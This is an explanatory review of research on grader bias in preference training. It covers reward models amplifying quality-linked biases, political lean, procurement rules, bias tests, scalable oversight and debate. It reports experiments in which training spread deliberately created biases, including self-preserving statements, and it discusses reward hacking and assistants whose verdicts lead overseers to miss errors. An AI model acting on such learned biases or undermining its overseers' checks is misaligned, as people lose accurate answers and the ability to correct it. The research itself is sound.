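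GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair. Only the preferred answer mentioned "AI" in 41% of pairs, while only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. The pattern was similar in a smaller check with human graders, where the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

When GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers that differed in little except whether they contained the word "AI", it chose the answer without the word 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 77% of such pairs. The reward model learned the opposite of the grader's preference because the rankings recorded only which answer won, not why.

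Training the model on this preference data then raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%. More accurate graders would not have prevented this, since the graders were already right about which answers were better.

Best-of-N selection had a similar effect. In one version of the experiment, the model mentioned "AI" in 45.4% of its answers regardless of the prompt. If a draft with the word always outscored a draft without it, the selected answer would contain it with probability 1 − 0.546^N. The observed rates were not far below that limit.

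| Drafts per question | Observed rate | Rate if biased drafts always won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 97.2% | over 99.9% |

The feature can be more harmful than a word. Hahm and colleagues got the same kind of increase for nine other biases, including praise for Tesla or Coca-Cola, claims that one sex is superior, and statements in which the model tries to preserve itself. The link with quality can also be weak. Choosing the best of 16 drafts raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 11% to 33% when those answers were only slightly better, but did not raise it when they were no better.

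Hahm and colleagues found that biased answers can become more common even when the reward model has never seen the biased data. They tried four public reward models, all of which preferred answers without the word "AI" when the content was otherwise similar. The biased answers still spread because they were better, and the reward models correctly scored them higher. The bias can also spread through the data alone. Two ordinary models with no built-in link became more likely to mention "AI" after training with the biased reward, one going from 10% to 21% and the other from 11% to 15%. In a separate test, a preference dataset with only 5% biased pairs was enough to affect which drafts a reward model selected.

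Existing remedies reduced the bias mainly by limiting how much the model improved. Training with one reward model designed to resist reward hacking produced answers that beat the original model's more than 90% of the time, but every answer contained the word. Two other designs held the bias to 59% and 67%, but their win rates were only 64% and 70%. Repeatedly collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model suppressed the bias by the fifth round, but also slowed improvement in quality.

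The more direct fix is to break the link by having graders compare answers that are equally good and differ only in the suspect trait. Suppose a drug company wrote the clearest medical text in an advisor's training data. The advisor's clearest answers might then recommend that company's product, and graders who rewarded clarity would also reward the recommendation. Comparing equally clear answers with and without the product would expose this, but only if the developer already suspected the product. Hahm and colleagues also tested a method for finding unknown biases by looking for prompts where a model's answers fall into two distinct groups with different scores. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased model and only two for an ordinary one, but its false positive rate in identifying the prompts that triggered the bias was 56%.

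Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between quality and bias, in models with at most 8 billion parameters, and they leave open whether it arises in normal training. To look for it, developers could measure which traits are more common in an advisor's better answers before optimization. They could then check whether those traits increase more than the improvement in quality would explain.

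## Graders' political beliefs and contested questions

Political questions usually mix facts, forecasts and values, and a grader's politics can distort each differently. Suppose a user asks an advisor whether the United States should raise its federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. The last increase before 2025 was in July 2009, to $7.25.

Part of any answer about raising the US federal minimum wage is settled fact. Prices rose by nearly half between 2009 and 2024, so the $7.25 wage bought about a third less at the end of that period. A grader who supports an increase might reward the false claim that the wage lost more than half its value, and one who opposes an increase might reward the false claim that its value barely changed.

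Economists disagree about how many jobs a $15 minimum wage would eliminate, so a good answer gives a range and explains what the disagreement depends on. Graders might instead reward a confident number that supports their political views.

Whether higher pay for some workers would justify fewer jobs for others is a value judgment, so two people could agree on every number and still answer differently. A grader who rewards only answers that share her conclusion makes no factual error, but training on her choices would pass her values on to everyone who consults the advisor.

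Clymer advises training on questions that graders have no preconceptions about. This would avoid much of the bias from graders' political beliefs, but users will still ask about contested questions such as the minimum wage.

### Ratings from liberals and conservatives

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ratings from different social groups produce different models. Its 1,095 participants, recruited in the United States and Germany, each rated five answers to prompts about gender. The answers came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes told to answer as, for example, a Republican voter or an empathetic person. Participants used five-point scales to rate each answer's toxicity, stereotyping, helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness (recognizing and considering the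 user's emotions).

Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a better rating for emotional awareness and 28% higher odds for sensitivity. The two groups did not differ significantly on toxicity or stereotyping, and their helpfulness ratings were almost identical (an odds ratio of 1.004). The similarity on helpfulness is mildly reassuring because developers often ask graders which answer is more helpful.

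The researchers then trained two versions of each of seven open models, one on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness and one on an equal number of conservatives' ratings. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the trained models' answers were emotionally aware. The versions trained on liberals' ratings gave about five more emotionally aware answers in every 100 (a difference of 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1). The two versions did not differ significantly in toxicity.

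Other groups produced differences of similar size. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's.

The political difference therefore concerned tone. Ali and colleagues did not test contested facts, but they gave the models 1,000 general-knowledge questions. The version trained on liberals' ratings did better in four of the seven pairs and worse in three, and the average difference was about a tenth of a percentage point. Training on ratings of tone evidently had little effect on the models' general knowledge, although science and history questions would not reveal a bias about the minimum wage.

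The 0.049 figure also depends on how GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness. If its standard is closer to that of liberals, models trained on liberals' ratings will score higher even if conservatives would disagree. Members of each group also disagreed with one another. When rating toxicity, liberals scored 0.39 and conservatives 0.33 on a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

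*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) tested political opinions more directly, using survey questions from the Pew Research Center. The study trained two copies of a model on the same questions and candidate answers. One copy received simulated feedback from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from an audience with the reverse proportions. The copies' answers diverged in all three model families tested, and stronger training increased the divergence, although individual answers did not always shift in the expected direction.

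The amplification that Shapira and colleagues describe would produce this effect. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans prefer answer A to answer B. The mostly Democratic audience chooses A 66% of the time, and the mostly Republican one 34%. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these shares into reward gaps of +0.66 and −0.66. If both copies start out giving A half the time, an optimization pressure of β = 5 leaves one giving it 96.5% of the time and the other 3.5%, a much larger difference than the one between the audiences.

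Simulated feedback probably overstates how much graders' political beliefs affect ordinary grading. Survey answers express a political opinion directly, whereas a grader comparing two long replies also responds to clarity, completeness and tone.

### A political lean from truthfulness data

Reward models can also acquire a political lean when their training data contains almost no politics. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics for *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. Three public reward models trained on human preferences all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

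Preference data mixes many goals, so the researchers trained new reward models solely to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets, which covered facts from Wikipedia, school science, questions that tend to elicit falsehoods, and simple facts written by AI. They searched for political content, found it in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and removed it. They then trained models of three sizes on each dataset, repeating each combination five times. Left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations, and larger models usually leaned further left.

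The political lean varied by topic. Each number in the table is the overall lean plus the topic's adjustment, both taken from Fulay and colleagues' regressions. Negative numbers mean left-leaning statements scored higher. The columns use different reward scales, so numbers can't be compared across columns.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on truthfulness data |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
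| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Minimum wage | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The models may lean left because left-leaning statements are true more often, which is plausible for some statements about climate change. But the models trained on truthfulness leaned furthest left on labor unions and leaned right on the death penalty, and much of the disagreement on both topics is about values. One of the pairs sets a woman's right to choose an abortion against the claim that abortion should be illegal, and no science dataset can establish which is correct.

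The lean could also come from wording. If "not" appears more often in both false statements and right-leaning ones, a reward model could learn to score both lower. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It reproduced the political pattern for the AI-written facts but not for the other three datasets, so such wording probably doesn't explain most of the lean. The researchers could not entirely rule out that GPT-3.5 phrased one side's statements more appealingly.

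The models may instead have learned before this training that factual-sounding text and left-leaning views tend to occur together. Training them to reward factual-sounding text would then also raise the scores they give left-leaning views. Fulay and colleagues do not determine the cause. Training the same models with the true and false labels shuffled would help identify it, because any remaining lean could not have come from learning to reward truth.

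These reward models leaned left without learning from anyone's political preferences, so a developer who finds a political lean in an advisor cannot assume that the graders caused it.

### Before the graders or after

Researchers disagree about when political bias enters a model, as they do about sycophancy. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found more left-leaning than right-leaning content in every training dataset it examined. Models' political stances correlated strongly with those in the data, and most models already showed this correlation before any post-training.

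Two other studies attribute the bias to later training. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models from three families before and after this training and concluded that it introduces or greatly amplifies their partisan positions. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about which side models take in international conflicts, and found that the language of the prompt can amplify the bias.

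These findings may be compatible, because a model trained only to predict text can represent both parties' views, and later training can determine which of them it expresses by default. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) offers some support for this. It identifies a direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B that separates tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress, and argues that later training leaves this partisan structure intact even though the model's answers become more neutral.

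Later training also includes imitation of example answers, so even a clear before-and-after difference could not be attributed to the graders alone. The experiments that vary only the feedback are better evidence that graders affect a model's political lean, but they do not show how much of the lean in commercial models comes from graders.

### What a balanced pool can correct

Developers could recruit equal numbers of graders from each side. For a settled fact, this works only if the two sides' errors are opposite and equal. If a share w of the pool is progressive, with average error e_P, and the rest is conservative, with average error e_C, then

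pool error = w × e_P + (1 − w) × e_C

With w = 1/2, the pool error is zero only when e_P = −e_C. Suppose the $7.25 wage lost 32% of its purchasing power. The table shows three balanced pools.

| Progressives' average estimate | Conservatives' average estimate | Balanced pool's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 32% (correct) |
| 50% | 28% | 39% |
| 42% | 42% | 42% |

In the middle row, a pool with 18% progressives would get the right answer. But to choose that share, the developer would need to know both groups' errors, which requires already knowing the answer. The next question would probably require a different share.

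A balanced pool can also be less accurate than one drawn only from the side that is right. If one side picks the correct answer 90% of the time and the other 20%, a balanced pool picks it 55% of the time. The correct answer's lead in reward falls from 2.2 with the better-informed side alone to 0.2 with the balanced pool. Balance is still a sensible precaution for a developer who doesn't know which side is right and might otherwise recruit the side that is usually wrong.

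Forecasts have the same problem, and nobody can check their errors at the time of grading. A politically balanced pool of graders may also fail to reward honest uncertainty. Suppose graders prefer their own side's confident job-loss figure to a well-supported range 80% of the time, but prefer the range to the other side's figure 70% of the time. In a balanced pool, the range wins only 45% of comparisons against either figure, the average of 20% and 70%. Having AI systems debate the forecast might give graders better reasons for their choice, but would not by itself remove their preference for their own side.

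For value judgments, a balanced pool of graders can represent more people, but there is no correct answer to reach. Developers also have to decide which groups to balance. Equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would represent American independents badly and German voters even worse. Asking graders whether an answer describes their own side fairly may help, since they can judge that without agreeing on a conclusion.

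How developers combine the ratings matters too. When Ali and colleagues trained models to be less toxic, keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for majority votes and 0.039 when they kept only unanimous ratings. Keeping every rating also supplied more training examples. But averaging the ratings lowered toxicity by 0.229, even though it gives one label per answer, as majority voting does, so majority voting apparently discarded useful information about how strongly people disagreed.

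### "Truth-seeking" in federal procurement

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

That December, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out presidential policy, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The guidance defines truth-seeking as answering factual questions truthfully, prioritizing accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Its neutrality principle says that developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

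According to Government Executive (2025), the memo tells agencies to review existing contracts as well as new ones and sets a deadline of March 11, 2026 for updating their internal policies. *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (Kraus, 2025) describes the memo's main demands as transparency requirements. Guidance issued by the Department of Energy (2026) in May says agencies must put both principles into all new solicitations and orders for language models.

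OMB's definition of truth-seeking concerns what a model tells users, so an advisor that repeated true statements only because its graders approved of them could meet it without weighing any evidence. The neutrality principle covers only what developers do intentionally. A lean they introduced by accident, through a badly chosen pool of graders, would seem to fall outside it unless the answers were also untruthful.

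Supporters of the 2025 executive order on "woke" AI argue that officials need reliable answers and that ideology can distort them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) says that ideologies such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) have biased AI outputs at the expense of accuracy. Research gives this concern some basis. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews studies that found a mild to strong left-leaning bias in most leading models, especially on polarized topics. The order is also limited in scope. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), it says the government should be hesitant to regulate models sold privately but has an obligation not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda.

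Critics object that the order singles out one ideology as the problem. A Brookings commentary raises the question of what freedom from "ideological dogmas such as DEI" would mean in practice, since it surely cannot require models to favor discrimination. Supporters can reply that OMB's wording of the neutrality principle omits DEI and would apply equally to a conservative slant.

The more serious risk is that the government becomes another grader. A developer who wants a federal contract has a reason to train on what officials consider neutral, and officials have political interests. An agency could check an answer about the purchasing power of $7.25 against price data, but it would have to rely on someone's judgment of what counts as balanced when an answer weighs higher wages against more jobs.

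### How developers measure even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in the months after the order. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five versions range from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. The GPT-5 thinking model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, or amplifying the user's slant.

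The older models, GPT-4o and o3, scored 0.107 and 0.138, where lower is better, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Answers to charged liberal questions were less objective than answers to charged conservative ones. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but this figure is low partly because most conversations aren't political.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test that uses pairs of requests for the same kind of help from opposing sides, such as an essay for Democratic healthcare policy and one for Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the depth, engagement and evidence in the two responses for 1,350 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated even-handed on 97% of them, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. The comparison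 between models is imperfect because some ran with their usual standing instructions and others with none, and Anthropic had found that such instructions can make an appreciable difference.

Anthropic also trains Claude to be even-handed by rewarding answers that fit written character traits. One of these traits is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as liberal or conservative. This replaces some of the graders' political preferences with a rule the company chose. Fortune (2025) linked the test's publication to the administration's campaign against "woke AI", though Anthropic says it has trained on such traits since early 2024.

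Even-handedness is a good standard for value judgments, where an advisor should be able to present each side as its supporters would, but a poor one for settled facts. A model could write an excellent essay arguing that inflation had eroded the $7.25 minimum wage, and another that used invented figures to argue just as convincingly that it had not. The pair could score well for even-handedness even though the second essay was false. Anthropic's paired test does not measure factual accuracy, which the company lists as a separate goal.

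Both companies also rely on AI graders, which may have political leanings too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of judgments about even-handedness, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar test. Some of that agreement may reflect shared bias, as it may among human graders. The two models differed most over Llama 4, because they applied different standards. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

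## Helping graders check answers, and the pull of confirmation bias

Many graders in the studies so far worked in a hurry, some with only about three minutes for each judgment. If haste and missing knowledge cause most grading errors, developers could reduce those errors by giving graders more time, a search engine and an AI assistant. This is one form of scalable oversight, which aims to let people judge the work of AI systems that know more than they do. But graders may trust the assistant and adopt its mistakes.

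### An early success

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested the idea at Anthropic in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using a design called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the model, and the researchers compare the results with answers they already know.

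One task used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on specialized subjects. The other used questions about long stories from QuALITY, with five minutes for each. Participants could chat with the model however they liked.

| | Exam questions | Timed stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
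| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored higher than both people alone and the model alone, by about ten points or more. Participants said it helped to ask for single facts before an answer, and to ask the model about each option as a separate true-or-false question. For the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the text.

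The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and four people on each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group for outscoring the model without help. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which real graders of hard questions can't expect. Using the model made people more confident, and sometimes too confident. On the exam questions, when the group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence (99%), it was right 81% of the time.

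### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.52 messages in conversations that led to a correct answer and 5.60 in those that led to a wrong one. They did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model, but not on the timed stories.

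Longer conversations with the model didn't lead to better answers, as might have been expected if cross-examining it had produced the gains. Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the result has a simpler explanation, which is that people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. The transcripts don't prove this, because people probably talk longer about harder questions and might have done even worse on those without the conversation.

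A rough calculation shows how far the simple strategy could go. Suppose people know some of the answers and guess among four options on the rest. Their 57.2% accuracy then implies that they know about 43% of the answers. If they copy the model on the other 57%, and it is right 57.2% of the time, their accuracy is

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

which is almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues observed. The same calculation for the timed stories gives 72%, about five points too low. That fits the transcripts, since people could check a quotation against the story but had no such way to check a fact about chemistry. The calculation assumes that people can tell what they know, and that the model does equally well on the questions they know and the ones they don't.

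This strategy stops working as oversight as models improve. If people know a share k of the answers and the model is right a fraction a of the time, the strategy beats the model alone by k(1 − a). With k at 43%, that is 18 points for a model that is right 57% of the time but only 2 points for one that is right 95% of the time. The gain for the stronger model is probably even smaller, because it would already be right on most of the questions its graders can answer. On the questions they can't answer, graders accept the model's answer, so all its mistakes there get through, and training on those judgments would reward the mistakes.

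Recchia and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare oversight methods with open consultancy, in which the model chooses an answer, argues for it and leaves the decision to the person. A person who always accepts the model's answer will match the model's accuracy, so a useful method also has to beat that accuracy.

Beating it gets harder as the model improves. On two-option questions, suppose a grader rejects a fraction c of the model's wrong answers and a fraction w of its right ones. The grader's accuracy is a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c, which exceeds a only if

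c / w > a / (1 − a)

If a model is right 75% of the time, most of the answers graders reject will be wrong only if they reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones. If the model is right 95% of the time, they must reject wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate of right ones.

### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments using two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with a grammar based on logic. Few participants could have known the answers already.

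In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after chatting with a language model. The model alone was right 75% of the time and the people it assisted 69%, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Others who also read arguments for both options before the chat scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone. An extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports that the two-sided arguments improved accuracy on questions where the model was wrong, but not overall.

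The main study gave people better conditions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a starting probability, read an answer from GPT-4, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI tools. They knew the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 75% were correct. Half the participants also received six questions from GPT-4 for each answer, meant to help them check it.

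Recchia and colleagues registered three hypotheses in advance, each predicting that the guidance would help. The second and third express confidence in the correct answer as log-odds, where 0 is 50%, 1.15 is about 76% and 1.31 is about 79%.

| Measure | With guidance | Without guidance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: share of questions answered correctly | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |
| H2: final log-odds of the correct answer | 1.15 | 1.31 | 0.13 |
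| H3: rise in those log-odds from start to finish | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.09 |

The results supported none of the three hypotheses, and every difference was in the direction opposite to the one predicted. In the first wave of 67 people, those with guidance did significantly worse on all three measures, but the second wave of 39 showed no significant difference. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer, despite about 16 hours of research per person.

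The guidance was mediocre. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer, and only 55% of those it had marked as high priority.

### More confident in wrong answers

Participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". But they moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they weren't deferring blindly.

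Recchia and colleagues attribute the rising confidence to confirmation bias. One could object that a failed search for contradictions is evidence that an answer is right. Suppose someone is 75% confident that an answer is right, and research turns up a contradiction for half of all wrong answers and 5% of right ones. By Bayes' rule, finding no contradiction should raise their confidence to 85%, and finding one should lower it to 23%. So a careful person can reasonably become more confident in a wrong answer.

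But this can't explain a rise in the average. In the example, half the searches on wrong answers find a contradiction, so average confidence in those answers should fall from 75% to 54%. If it rises instead, people are reading too much into finding nothing, or their sources are misleading them. Confirmation bias would lead people to read too much into finding nothing, but so would overestimating how much a layperson can learn about surgery in 20 minutes. Everyone in the study saw GPT-4's answer before searching, so adding a group that searched first would show how much seeing the answer influenced the research.

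Recchia and colleagues say their results reveal little about scalable oversight in general. They tested simple methods on two-option questions with lay judges, and they think expert judges or stronger methods, such as multi-round debate, might fare better. GPT-4 is also an old model. A current one would presumably write better guidance and probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes could be harder for a layperson to find.

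### Critics for code

Helping graders has worked better in code review. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out errors in ChatGPT's code.

Training a critic raises the grader problem again, because someone has to judge the critiques. OpenAI addressed this by having contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. When the contractors ranked several critiques of that code, they knew of at least one real fault that a good critique should mention. Critics trained only on unmodified code performed much worse.

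CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. When contractors started from CriticGPT's draft, they wrote more thorough reviews than they did alone. These reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. The contractors seem to have helped mainly by deleting bad comments, which they did more often than adding new ones.

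McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers that it had flagged. Nobody independently checked who was right, so mistaken critiques may have persuaded some contractors.

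OpenAI did not train a model on the assisted ratings to see whether it wrote better code. McAleese and colleagues note that critics could remove some human biases and introduce new, consistent ones. If every grader uses the same critic, they could all miss the bugs it overlooks.

### Evidence without a verdict

Google DeepMind has studied assistance for people who check facts. In a talk about the project, *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024), Sophie Bridgers explained that average accuracy can mislead because an assistant may raise it while making people less accurate than they would be alone on the questions the assistant gets wrong. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), at the extreme, raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer.

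Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, looked for a way to help graders that avoids this. Their AI fact-checker searched the web and judged 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. It was right on 87.7% of them, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the human raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human votes for those sentences and the AI's judgments for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

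The researchers then showed different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did much better than unassisted raters when the verdict was right (86% accuracy), but significantly worse when it was wrong. The best results came from showing only the search results and quotations the AI had selected. This raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not lower it on the others (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help).

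A majority vote of raters with this evidence was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which brought the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since many of these raters could have taken part in earlier rounds. By a later round, the accuracy of individual raters working alone had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. The evidence no longer helped them significantly on the uncertain sentences, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues also chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

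### Fewer corrections with more help

Rishub Jain has since led two follow-ups on a wider range of tasks, with less encouraging results. The first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Choosing between their answers by confidence raised accuracy only slightly, from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.3%, partly because the model was often about as confident when wrong as when right.

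Seeing the model's two most likely answers with explanations raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3% on the questions where the model was least confident. The model alone scored 37.7%. Xu and colleagues found that people gained mainly by adopting correct suggestions and did not improve significantly when the suggestions were wrong.

The newest study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), covers 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous or a model is lying. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of them, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. If the correct answer had been chosen whenever either gave it, accuracy would have been 78.0%. People's errors were also less correlated with a model's errors (0.41) than two models' errors were with each other (0.60), so human judgments contained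 information that a second model would not have added.

Much of this advantage disappeared when people received help. In one method, they saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without confidence scores. The table converts the results to counts per 1,000 questions.

| | People alone | People with Sonnet's candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Right where Sonnet was wrong (347 questions) | 127 | 71 |
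| Wrong where Sonnet was right (653 questions) | 155 | 107 |
| Right overall | 625 | 617 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people were right on only 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, down from 36.7%. A second method, in which Google's Gemini split each question into smaller ones and usually filled in the answers, raised overall accuracy to 64.5%. But it cut people's accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong from 36.2% to 21.8%. In one of the datasets, people identified 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks.

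Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On a dataset about lying models, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not design these comparisons to establish cause and effect. On two datasets, the models' own scores also came from runs with web search, which the assistants lacked. This may explain some of the bad advice.

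### What separates the successes from the failures

Assistance worked best when it gave graders something they could check. A reader can look up a quotation in a story or on a web page, and a programmer can run the line of code that a critic complains about. Recchia and colleagues' participants could seldom check answers about surgery or evidence law this way, so they relied on what they knew about the model's general reliability. The Google DeepMind results suggest that verdicts can do harm even when the evidence presented with them is useful.

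Graders also need to be better than the model at something. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which teams of people and AI usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, but better than either alone when the person was stronger. Jain and colleagues found a subset of the work where people had the advantage by sending them only the sentences on which the AI was unsure. This approach depends on the AI's confidence indicating where it is likely to be wrong. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and forms of assistance. Even when they used the best rule for choosing between person and model in each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two. The questions that matter most for grader bias may be the hardest to select this way, because a model that learned a misconception from its graders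 may state it with full confidence.

The studies seem to disagree partly because they make different comparisons. CriticGPT clearly outperformed contractors working alone, but teams of contractors and CriticGPT found no more problems than CriticGPT did by itself. The teams may still be useful for reducing false complaints, which would also mislead training. But these results do not show that people can catch what the critic misses.

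A grader might correctly reject a faulty proof because of a harmless step and never notice the real mistake. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides datasets in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors in the flawed solutions. Researchers could use them to test whether assisted graders find the actual errors, which would be better evidence of oversight than the number of correct verdicts.

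## Debate before judges who are sometimes systematically wrong

People who check an AI system's answer on their own may find nothing against it even when it is wrong. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, has a second AI system look for flaws. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers to a question, a person judges which side has the better case, and training rewards the winner.

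Suppose two copies of an advisor debate whether a painkiller is safe to take with alcohol. The first says yes and cites a trial. The second replies that the trial excluded heavy drinkers and quotes the relevant sentence. The judge might never have found this flaw alone, but can read that sentence and decide whether the exclusion matters.

### When arguing for the truth pays

Suppose the winner of a debate receives a reward of 1 and the loser 0. If judges choose the true side with probability q, arguing for it earns q on average, and arguing for the false side earns 1 − q. Training therefore favors true answers only if q is above one half. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea that truth is easier to defend as a central premise of the method. The usual argument for this premise is that an opponent can defeat a false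 claim with a single good objection that the judge understands.

A judge's prior belief can cancel this advantage. Suppose the arguments in a debate are strong enough to triple the odds of the true answer. An undecided judge moves from odds of 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%, and chooses the true side. A judge who starts out 80% confident in the false answer moves from 1:4 to 3:4, or 43%, and still chooses the false side. If most judges resemble the second one, training rewards the debater who defends the misconception, even though the other side had better arguments. This calculation assumes that judges weigh the arguments fairly, which confirmation bias would make less likely.

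### Judges with opposing beliefs about COVID-19

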